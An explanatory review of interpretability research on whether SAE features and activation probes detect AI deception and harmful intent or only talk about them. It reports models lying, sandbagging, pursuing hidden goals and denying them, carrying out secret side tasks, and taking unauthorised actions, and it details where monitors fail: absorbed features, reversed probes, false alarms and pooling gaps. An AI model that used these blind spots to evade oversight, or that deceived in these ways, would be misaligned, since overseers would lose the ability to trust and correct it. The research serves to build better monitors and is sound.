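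They also saw a feature for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity activate when a user asked Claude a harmless question about itself, such as "How do you feel?" They don't interpret this as a sign of malicious goals. Claude might, for example, use ideas about dangerous AI to explain that it is meant to be harmless.

### Can a model be sycophantic without the concept?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a model can be sycophantic, or overly eager to please, without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. A system can behave in a certain way without representing that it does so. People who often interrupt others, for example, are rarely thinking about interrupting while they do it.

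The concept of sycophancy can also be active when a model isn't being sycophantic, such as when it explains sycophancy to a student. In an example from Chalmers, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, but the model could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we still wouldn't know whether the model aims at it, believes it or merely supposes it.

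*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature labelled "sycophantic praise", whose strongest examples are lines of extravagant flattery from dialogue. The feature might well be active when a model writes similar lines. But a model can also be sycophantic by quietly changing its assessment to match the user's opinion, and then there may be no flattering language for the feature to respond to.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a possible case of a model deceiving without activating its deception features. They gave 38 models a transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and other players demand to know which side it is on. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies examined. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions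 was reliably active, and the game's theme of secret roles might have activated it even if the model had told the truth.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few features whose activity differed sharply between instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive. Some features in layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, and others in layer 32 were much more active under deceptive ones. But these features could be responding to the instruction rather than the behaviour, because the two always changed together. Comparing runs in which a model obeys an instruction to deceive with runs in which it refuses would help to separate them.

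### Does steering answer Chalmers?

One reply to Chalmers is that steering with a feature can produce the behaviour. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally pointed out that the saying is old. After Templeton and colleagues raised the sycophantic-praise feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius. Raising a feature for secrecy made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. In both cases steering changed how Claude treated the user, instead of just making it write about flatterers or liars, so the features can't be connected only to the topic.

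But these results show that a feature can cause the behaviour, not that it does so when nobody intervenes. Amplifying a feature may work like telling an actor to flatter someone. The actor uses the concept of flattery to follow the instruction, but most flatterers don't need one. Grindrod notes that noticeable effects usually require raising a feature above its normal range, which often makes the output nonsensical or repetitive, although successful steering still suggests that the feature has some causal role.

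Reducing a feature's activity during spontaneous flattery would be more informative. If the feature was active and reducing it stopped the flattery without otherwise damaging the output, the feature would probably have been contributing to the flattery. How active a feature is isn't, alone, a good guide to its effect. Templeton and colleagues removed features one at a time while the model processed a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer.

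DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B while it lied about its role, but it continued to lie whether they turned the features down or up. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a banana feature. One would expect this result from Chalmers's argument, but turning down a feature that is already inactive would also have no effect. If several features contribute to the lie, turning down one may also leave enough others active to produce it.

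The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. In the Llama replication by Ronge and colleagues, a mild increase in a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. A failed attempt at steering therefore does not prove that a feature is unrelated to a behaviour.

Steering shows that some features can influence what a model does, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's argument, which requires only that the behaviour can sometimes occur without the concept. To refute it for a particular behaviour, researchers would have to show that the feature is active whenever the behaviour occurs, including when nobody has instructed or steered the model.

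### What a silent feature can mean

The deception features did not activate in the game, possibly because the model was lying without representing the concept of deception. There are several other possible explanations, which have different consequences for a monitor.

A larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the medium one and eleven in the largest. A deception feature might likewise split into features for fraud, disguise, white lies and many other kinds of deception. Two of the silent features in the Gemma model were labelled "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", so there was little reason to expect them to respond to a lie about a game.

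Feature labels don't reliably show how a concept has been split across features. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related features in layer 18 and chose ten words or phrases to fit each feature's description. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. The feature with the most suitable label may therefore not be the best one to monitor.

A narrow feature can take over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and Ma and colleagues describe it as competition between nested features. A small calculation shows how the penalty on total activity can cause it. Let D and L be perpendicular directions of length 1, where D represents deception and L represents false reports about tests. Every false report is also a deception, so its activation is D + L, while other deceptions have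 only D.

With one feature for D and another for L, reconstructing a false report requires a strength of 1 on both, for a total of 2. A dictionary can instead contain D and the combined direction (D + L)/√2, which also has length 1. The combined feature reconstructs the false report exactly with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because this lowers the penalty, training favours the second dictionary if false reports are common enough. The general deception feature is then active on other deceptions but inactive on false reports about tests. It could have very good examples and a label that looks accurate, and still miss the kind of deception that matters most to someone supervising an AI programmer.

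An SAE's dictionary may contain no feature for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. Rare concepts were more likely to be missing. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They trained their SAEs on text without any conversations in the format Claude uses with users, so examples of an AI assistant deceiving its user were presumably very rare in that text.

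A model may represent a concept even if the SAE has no single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some information may also be in the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35 percent of the variance in their models.

If the relevant information is spread over many features, reading them together should work better than reading one. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 features whose descriptions contained deception-related words such as "lie" and "deceit". A logistic classifier used each feature's maximum, minimum and average activation over a response. It caught most lies while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of honest responses, but catching more than 99 percent of lies meant wrongly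 flagging over 10 percent of honest responses.

This result is compatible with individual features not activating in the game, because the classifier could learn from examples which of the 1,598 features were useful and how to combine them. The result doesn't show that the labels were accurate. Comparing this classifier with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much the labels helped.

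In the insider-trading experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues, averages over unlabelled features separated cases in which a Llama model made a prohibited trade from cases in which it refused. For a smaller model, the researchers looked up some of the features that differed most, and the labels included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". Such features may only show that a trade is taking place, and might respond equally to a legal one.

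SAE features also don't seem to make deception easier to detect than the original activations do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two in Gemma-2-27B, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. On most datasets, detectors using SAE features were about as good as those using the activations, or slightly worse. The SAE seems to have preserved most of the useful information without isolating deception itself. Either kind of detector could still be relying on vocabulary, unless the honest responses in its tests use the same words as the lies.

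## Do activation monitors flag dangerous intent or talk about danger?

A feature labelled "deception" can stay inactive while a model lies, so developers may prefer to train a probe for deception directly. Training one requires many examples of a model deceiving, which models rarely produce unprompted. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) therefore told the model to be dishonest and used the instruction as the label.

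Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each training example has two versions, which share the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", but have different system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One system prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The researchers record the activation at each token of the reply in one layer and train a logistic probe to tell which system prompt came before the reply. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe doesn't see the part of the statement that makes it true or false.

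To score a new response, the monitor averages the probe's readings over the response's tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using harmless conversations, for example at the value that only 1 percent of them exceed. The monitor will then raise false alarms on about 1 percent of similar conversations, but the rate could be very different on other kinds of text.

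Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probes had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). These tests have little in common with sentences about whales, so the probes must have learned something that carries over. But Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves acknowledged that the probes can detect deception as a topic.

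### False alarms on jokes and recited lines

Gupta and colleagues tested two of the original probes, both for Llama-3.3-70B, on responses that contain falsehoods but aren't meant to fool anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one on instruction pairs and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

| What the model is doing | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line | 87–100% with either probe |
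| Answering as a medieval peasant | 4% with the instruction-pair probe, 96% with the role-play probe |
| Answering as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating someone's lie | Under 36% with either probe |

In the recital test, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and says the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". The probes nearly always flagged this, even though nobody was being deceived.

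Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes may be detecting role-play, false information or just text related to deception. The last explanation doesn't fit all the results in the table. The prompts for paraphrasing and translation describe a lie and the motive for it in detail, so a pure topic detector should have flagged those too. The probes seem to respond more when the model states a falsehood itself than when it rewords someone else's. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because the paraphrases and translations also included neutral commentary, such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response", which could dilute the signal.

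Natarajan and colleagues saw similar mistakes in Gemma 2 9B. The probe trained on the default instruction pair often flagged fiction. In another case, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe still flagged the answer. The instruction to downplay information may have raised the probe's score whether or not the model followed it.

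### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless argue that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
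| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Switching from facts about science to facts about history changes the content of the replies but not the instruction to deceive, while switching from "tell white lies" to "conceal information" changes the kind of deception. Changing the kind of deception mattered far more than changing the content, so the researchers conclude that the probes learn intent.

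However, these percentages depend on which options the researchers tried. Suppose that one instruction pair gives an average AUROC of 0.5 and another gives 0.9, while the choice of facts raises or lowers the result by 0.05. The choice of pair then accounts for 94 percent of the variance. If we replace the worse pair with one that averages 0.85, that share falls to 20 percent, although the choice of facts matters as much as before. Natarajan and colleagues wrote dozens of instruction pairs, including seven controls about non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. Any control probes among the 2,000 would have detected deception poorly and so increased the share of variance due to the instruction pair.

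Even a fair comparison wouldn't separate intent from the wording of the instruction. The reply is identical in both versions, so the probe can't learn from the reply's words. But the activations on the reply can contain information from the system prompt, including the fact that it used the word "deceptive". A probe that detects "the prompt asked for deception" would do perfectly in training, whether or not the model formed anything like an intention.

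*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour, such as an instruction in the system prompt or an admission in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by between 8 and 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

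A result of 0.51 is close to guessing, but it doesn't prove that the earlier success came from recognising words. The filtered reasoning may be where the model decided to underperform, so filtering could remove real signs of intent along with the incriminating words. A model trained to sandbag silently may also do so automatically, without representing that it is holding back.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Natarajan and colleagues removed differences in reply content but kept the instruction, while the study of textual evidence removed the instruction or reasoning. A probe could therefore ignore what a reply says about whales, respond strongly to an earlier request to deceive, and fail once that request is gone. The studies differ on whether to call this signal "intent". For a monitor, the name matters less than the conditions under which the signal appears, since a model that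 deceives on its own initiative won't have a system prompt telling it to.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests how one probe could contain both kinds of signal. It breaks activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. The components a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data, while those that transfer to new tests seem to encode the same contrast more abstractly. A probe limited to components whose examples suggested a transferable form of deception closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable result on an insider-trading test, but only 25 percent on a sandbagging test.

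### Probes that work backwards

No single instruction pair worked well on all ten datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used. The default pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best general-purpose pair averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but this required looking at the test results first. In new tests built around 16 types of deception, the probe for the matching type ranked in the top three for only eight of them.

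The default probe scored 0.374 on a dataset in which a model is pressured to contradict facts it knows. This is below 0.5, so the probe tended to give honest responses higher deception scores than lies. A post titled *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports a more extreme reversal. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of about 0.16 to 0.27 in five models. Multiplying every score by −1 would have made them fairly good detectors, but one would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to do this.

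Like the truth probes that failed on negated statements, these probes must have learned a property that accompanies deception in one setting and honesty in the other. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests but collapsed when the kind of text changed.

More varied training doesn't always solve the problem. Anthropic collected lies that open models had told in 12 settings and trained the same models to say whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie seen in training, but the AUROC on other types was only about 0.70 to 0.75. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models rather than probes, so the difficulty isn't just that probes are too simple.

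A probe can also have a high AUROC when the model it monitors doesn't intend to deceive. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers took records of a Gemini model using software tools, sometimes deceptively, and replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They trained probes on GLM's activations, and the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had only read about the deception, so this probe was detecting deception described in the text. That may be useful for reviewing an agent's records, but it isn't evidence that a probe can tell when the model it is attached to intends to deceive.

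### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

A stronger test keeps the text the same and changes only whether it is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with probes meant to detect statements the model believes to be false. The researchers avoid "intent" because it is so hard to establish.

They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, and used up to 152,980 of them to train the probes. Many transcripts begin with an honest or deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer but true after an honest one. If the assistant deceived the user and then admits it, the transcript counts as honest, because only the final reply matters. A probe that detected deception anywhere in the conversation would misclassify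 these admissions as deceptive.

The most important tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one had it. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which denial was false. The probes separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At thresholds chosen beforehand, they flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

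The lies and the honest denials came from different models, so a difference between the models might have helped to separate them. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. For two others, it was 0.81 and 0.83. The remaining model, trained to underperform at maths, had an AUROC of only 0.63. That rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model may not have represented itself as having the goal before then.

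One of the eight models provides evidence that the probe does not simply recognise a goal familiar from fine-tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to enterprise customers and only 2 percent of its denials to free users, with false-alarm rates of about 2 percent in both cases. The model's weights and the goal were the same in both cases, so a probe that detected familiarity should have flagged the denials to free users too.

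They suggest that the version of the model that talks to free users might "believe" it has no such goal. This explanation fits the interpretation that the probe tracks what the model currently represents as true. It also means that developers who use the probe to look for dangerous goals before releasing a model may miss a hidden goal that isn't active during the interview.

A simpler method worked about as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with the probe's 0.908. The probe may therefore be detecting much the same information that already influences the model's next word.

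Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the probes to monitor agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent had instructions to complete a second task secretly. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers as the alarm signal. On two benchmarks, this signal reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that used another language model to read the agent's actions.

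The honest examples included earlier steps from the same runs, when the agent had received secret instructions to misbehave but hadn't yet acted on them. A probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged those steps too. The later steps contain visible evidence of the secret task, so this test is stronger evidence that the monitor is useful than that it detects intent. On the benchmark with longer runs, a general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

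### Deception without lies, and harm without deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately excluded misleading statements that are true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from an American court case. A lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had once had one. His reply was true but falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

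Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but true answer to each of 97 questions. Asked to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, fewer than expected from guessing.

Berger also trained two sets of probes to distinguish true from false statements, one on isolated statements and the other on statements that answered a question. Berger then tested how often each set flagged each kind of answer, presenting the answers in the format that set was trained on.

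| Model and format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isolated | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, with question | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, isolated | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, with question | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, isolated | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, with question | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

All the probes for isolated statements caught lies much more often than misleading truths. Including the question narrowed the gap, and reversed it for Mistral. Berger suggests that the probes trained on dialogue might be detecting deceptiveness as well as falsity.

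Another explanation is that the probes detect answers that don't fit the question. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is a statement about what most African predators hunt. Answers that harmlessly change the subject would be a useful control. Berger also wrote the answers, which the model might not have chosen itself, so the experiment tests how the model represents misleading text, not whether it intends to mislead.

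The results in *AgentDecept* support the same conclusion. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, the probe for falsification caught 56.8 percent of cases. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and evasive wording caught 35.9 percent.

A model can also have dangerous aims without being deceptive about them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a deceptive version of Mistral 7B with a "fanatic", which rationalises its harmful behaviour. The researchers built a probe from yes-or-no answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It detected the deceptive model 96 percent of the time and the fanatic 33 percent.

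When the models processed rationalisations that someone else had written, a second probe flagged both models every time. A monitor like this could flag a model that is reading a justification for harm but miss one that has adopted it. Detecting inner conflict or concealment is therefore a poor substitute for detecting danger in general.

### Trigger words and quotations

Other monitors look for dangerous requests from users. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that use the activation at the last token of a prompt to label the request as harmful or not. They were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used for training. On harmful requests from two other datasets, no classifier caught more than 44 percent, and one caught none of the requests in one dataset.

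To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, false alarms fell to between 0 and 17 percent, so the form of the requests had caused most of them.

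The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. On the original datasets, a simple text classifier that only counts words and short phrases did about as well as the probes, which suggests that those datasets could be classified without understanding harm.

When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models themselves answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets. As with the object-hallucination probes, a monitor may make mistakes because it learned cues that worked on its training examples, even if the model has the information needed to avoid them.

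*The Illusion of Intent* found that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper attributes this to reliance on surface cues, which seems right. But if the probes had only lost information, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5. This is another reversal, with the probes usually scoring harmless prompts above harmful ones, so the two sets of prompts must have differed in something other than the removed words.

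Monitors that read text have made the same mistakes. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful or false claims and on replies that repeat those claims to reject them. One classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 95 percent of the false claims and 98 percent of the replies correcting them, so it was apparently detecting the topic.

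GPT-4 did much better, wrongly flagging 10 percent of the corrections and 9 percent of the replies to hate speech. Its error rate was 16 percent on cases where it had confused use with mention in a separate test, and 5 percent where it had told them apart. Current models may well do better. But the comparison shows that confusing danger with talk of danger isn't specific to activation monitors, and that replacing a text classifier with a probe won't automatically fix it.

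### What Anthropic's system cards report

Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had experimented with interpretability methods as part of its alignment assessment. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

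According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that card, the monitoring used SAE features for concepts including reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system sampled training transcripts, selected those with feature activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

The 99th percentile is a relative cutoff, so this method selects the strongest activations even if the model has done nothing wrong. It therefore uses the features to pick out transcripts and the later filtering to check them for problems. This assumes less than treating a high "deception" reading as proof of deceptive intent.

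The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's finding that earlier versions of the model had taken reckless or unauthorised actions to complete users' tasks. Features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during some of this behaviour. The actions were also visible in the transcripts, which makes the evidence stronger than feature activations alone. But it doesn't show whether the features caused the actions, or how often they are active when a model does something similar for a legitimate reason.

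Anthropic also warned about interpreting changes in these readings. In a passage quoted in *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, it reported that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. If a "deception" reading falls between two versions, the newer model might be less deceptive, or the feature might no longer have the same role.

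### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that works well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that a share π of responses is deceptive, the monitor catches a share r of them, and it raises false alarms on a share f of the others. Then

share of alarms that are genuine = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In a hypothetical example, a service produces one million responses, of which ten are deceptive. A monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate catches nine of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine.

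Now suppose 20,000 of the honest responses discuss deception because users are writing crime novels, studying fraud or learning to recognise scams. If the monitor flags half of these and 1 percent of the rest, the result is as follows.

| Kind of response | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about other things | 979,990 | 1% | 9,800 |
| Honest, discussing deception | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
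| Deceptive | 10 | 90% | 9 |

About one alarm in 2,200 is now genuine. The 2 percent of responses that discuss deception cause slightly more than half of the alarms. A developer who had measured false alarms only on conversations unrelated to deception would have expected half as many alarms.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose every deceptive response scores higher than 98 percent of honest responses, but the other 2 percent, which all discuss deception, score higher still. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1 percent of honest responses would flag half of the discussions of deception and catch none of the deceptive responses.

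The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* shows a milder version of this with real data. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9 percent of deceptive records when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of neutral turns. With a limit of 2 percent, it caught 56.8 percent.

In the invented example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half of the alarms to be correct. Whether a higher rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged responses. Sending 2 percent of responses to a slower, more accurate check might be practical, but blocking them would stop about 20,000 honest responses to prevent nine deceptive ones.

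## How can a monitor be built and tested to tell talk from intent?

Honest conversations about deception can set off many false alarms. A developer can try to reduce them by changing the training examples, the tokens the monitor reads, the way it pools them, or what happens after an alarm. Each change has a drawback, and some make the monitor miss more real deception.

### Training on examples that discuss the behaviour

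*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured how badly a probe can perform when it is built without hard negatives. Schwarz built concept vectors for five open models from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95 percent of harmful requests. Schwarz then tested the same vectors and thresholds on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar wording, but only one asked for something harmful. In a pair about malware, for instance, one might ask for help releasing it and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

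| | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The broad test took its harmless requests from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals. So a monitor can pass a well-known test for false alarms and still flag nearly everyone who has a good reason for working on a dangerous topic.

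In 83 to 93 percent of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one. But a monitor needs one threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 on one topic, and 3 and 2 on another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, yet any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scores 3 also flags the harmless one that scores 4.

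Training on matched pairs greatly raised the AUROC on held-out pairs, to between 0.980 and 0.995, in the three models that Schwarz tested this way. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. However, a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 after the same training. Language models wrote the pairs and may have used slightly different vocabulary for harmful and harmless requests. The same doubt applies to the probes of Natarajan and colleagues, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets when trained and tested on parts of the same dataset.

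A classifier that only counts words should therefore fail on a good set of hard negatives. Abdelwahab and colleagues took the templates for their paired examples from old books, relabelled every example with a separate classifier, and kept only pairs with opposite labels. These precautions control sentence structure but not vocabulary. For negation, pairs such as "She is deceptive, not angry" and "She is angry, not deceptive" also control vocabulary, because both sentences contain exactly the same words.

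The negatives should also include separate examples of each status, because the hallucination probes trained on other kinds of unasserted mention still made many mistakes on hedged mentions. Some positives should look like negatives, such as a deceptive model's false claim that "I did not skip any tests." If every denial in the training data is honest, a probe may learn that denials are harmless.

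Hard negatives take a lot of work to produce. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a 2017 data breach happened. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Even after training on hard negatives, the main probe flagged 6.7 percent of them, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. It also flagged 11.5 percent of longer conversations about security that never became malicious.

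These rates partly reflect how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. The data they used to choose it contained no hard negatives. A service for security professionals would want different weights, and would have to accept more missed attacks in return.

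### Which tokens to read

Prompt tokens are the natural place to monitor for dangerous requests, and the Gemini probes read only the prompt. But prompt tokens work poorly for detecting what the model itself intends, because they contain the user's words. A concept's signal on those tokens can be nearly as high when the user forbids the concept as when the user asks for it.

The token just before the reply is a more promising place to read, since emotion readings there in Claude predicted the reply much better than readings at the end of the user's message. A system that reads there can also intervene before the model writes anything. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) identifies this as the main advantage of probes for hallucination. In every model it tested above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucination at least as well as the probe did, but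 that confidence is not available until the model starts writing. However, a reading before the reply will miss any plan the model forms later.

Reply tokens cover what the model goes on to do, but they also contain the vocabulary of any crime story the user requests. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly affected their probes, but they compared only different parts of the reply and the chat's formatting tokens. Their result therefore doesn't show that a developer could use the tokens of the user's message instead.

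Another option is to append a fixed question about honesty and read the activations on the answer, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. The words at those tokens are then the same whether or not the user is a crime novelist. Each question requires extra computation and has to be specific enough to cover the behaviour.

The developer must also decide which activations to read at each token. Most probes read the residual stream, but a probe can also read what the attention heads or the MLPs add to it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP outputs worked best for detecting dangerous chemistry in all three models tested, while attention outputs worked best for biology in two of the three. Neither was best in every case, so the choice needs testing for each application.

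### Why the maximum catches mentions too

Averaging can easily hide a brief signal. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of pooling linear probe readings in a Llama model that handles both text and images. They measured F1, which is high only when a detector catches most real cases and most of its alarms are correct.

| Dataset | Last token | Average | Maximum |
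|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotional text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The maximum works well because only a few tokens in a relevant passage carry a clear signal. For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold was so high that only 5 to 10 percent of the tokens labelled with the concept exceeded it. Lower thresholds caught more of these tokens but also let in too many unrelated ones.

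Goldberg and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified attention head that looks for a concept and adds more of the same concept to the tokens it serves. If two tokens' readings differ by Δ before the head acts, the difference afterwards is

Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ

Here γ is how strongly the head attends to the concept, λ is how strongly it writes the concept back, and V is the variance of the readings the head attends to. All three are positive, so every gap grows. When a few readings are far above the rest, gaps near the top grow fastest, until the head attends almost entirely to the most extreme tokens and the relative differences fade.

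These experiments show that taking the maximum detects brief signals, but they didn't test whether it ignores brief mentions, because their negative examples lacked the concept entirely. A quoted "deceive" can set the maximum regardless of the surrounding text.

Long inputs make the problem worse. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance of containing at least one. Averaging can instead miss a real signal, because 100 tokens with a reading of 10 raise the average of such a prompt by only about 0.001. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found both kinds of failure on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

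| Pooling method | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of several maxima | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The window is a compromise. In a ten-token window, one token with a reading of 10 and nine with readings of 0 give a plain average of 1, while ten tokens at 10 give an average of 10. But the Gemini probe weights the tokens within the window, so a single word can still count for more than a tenth of the average.

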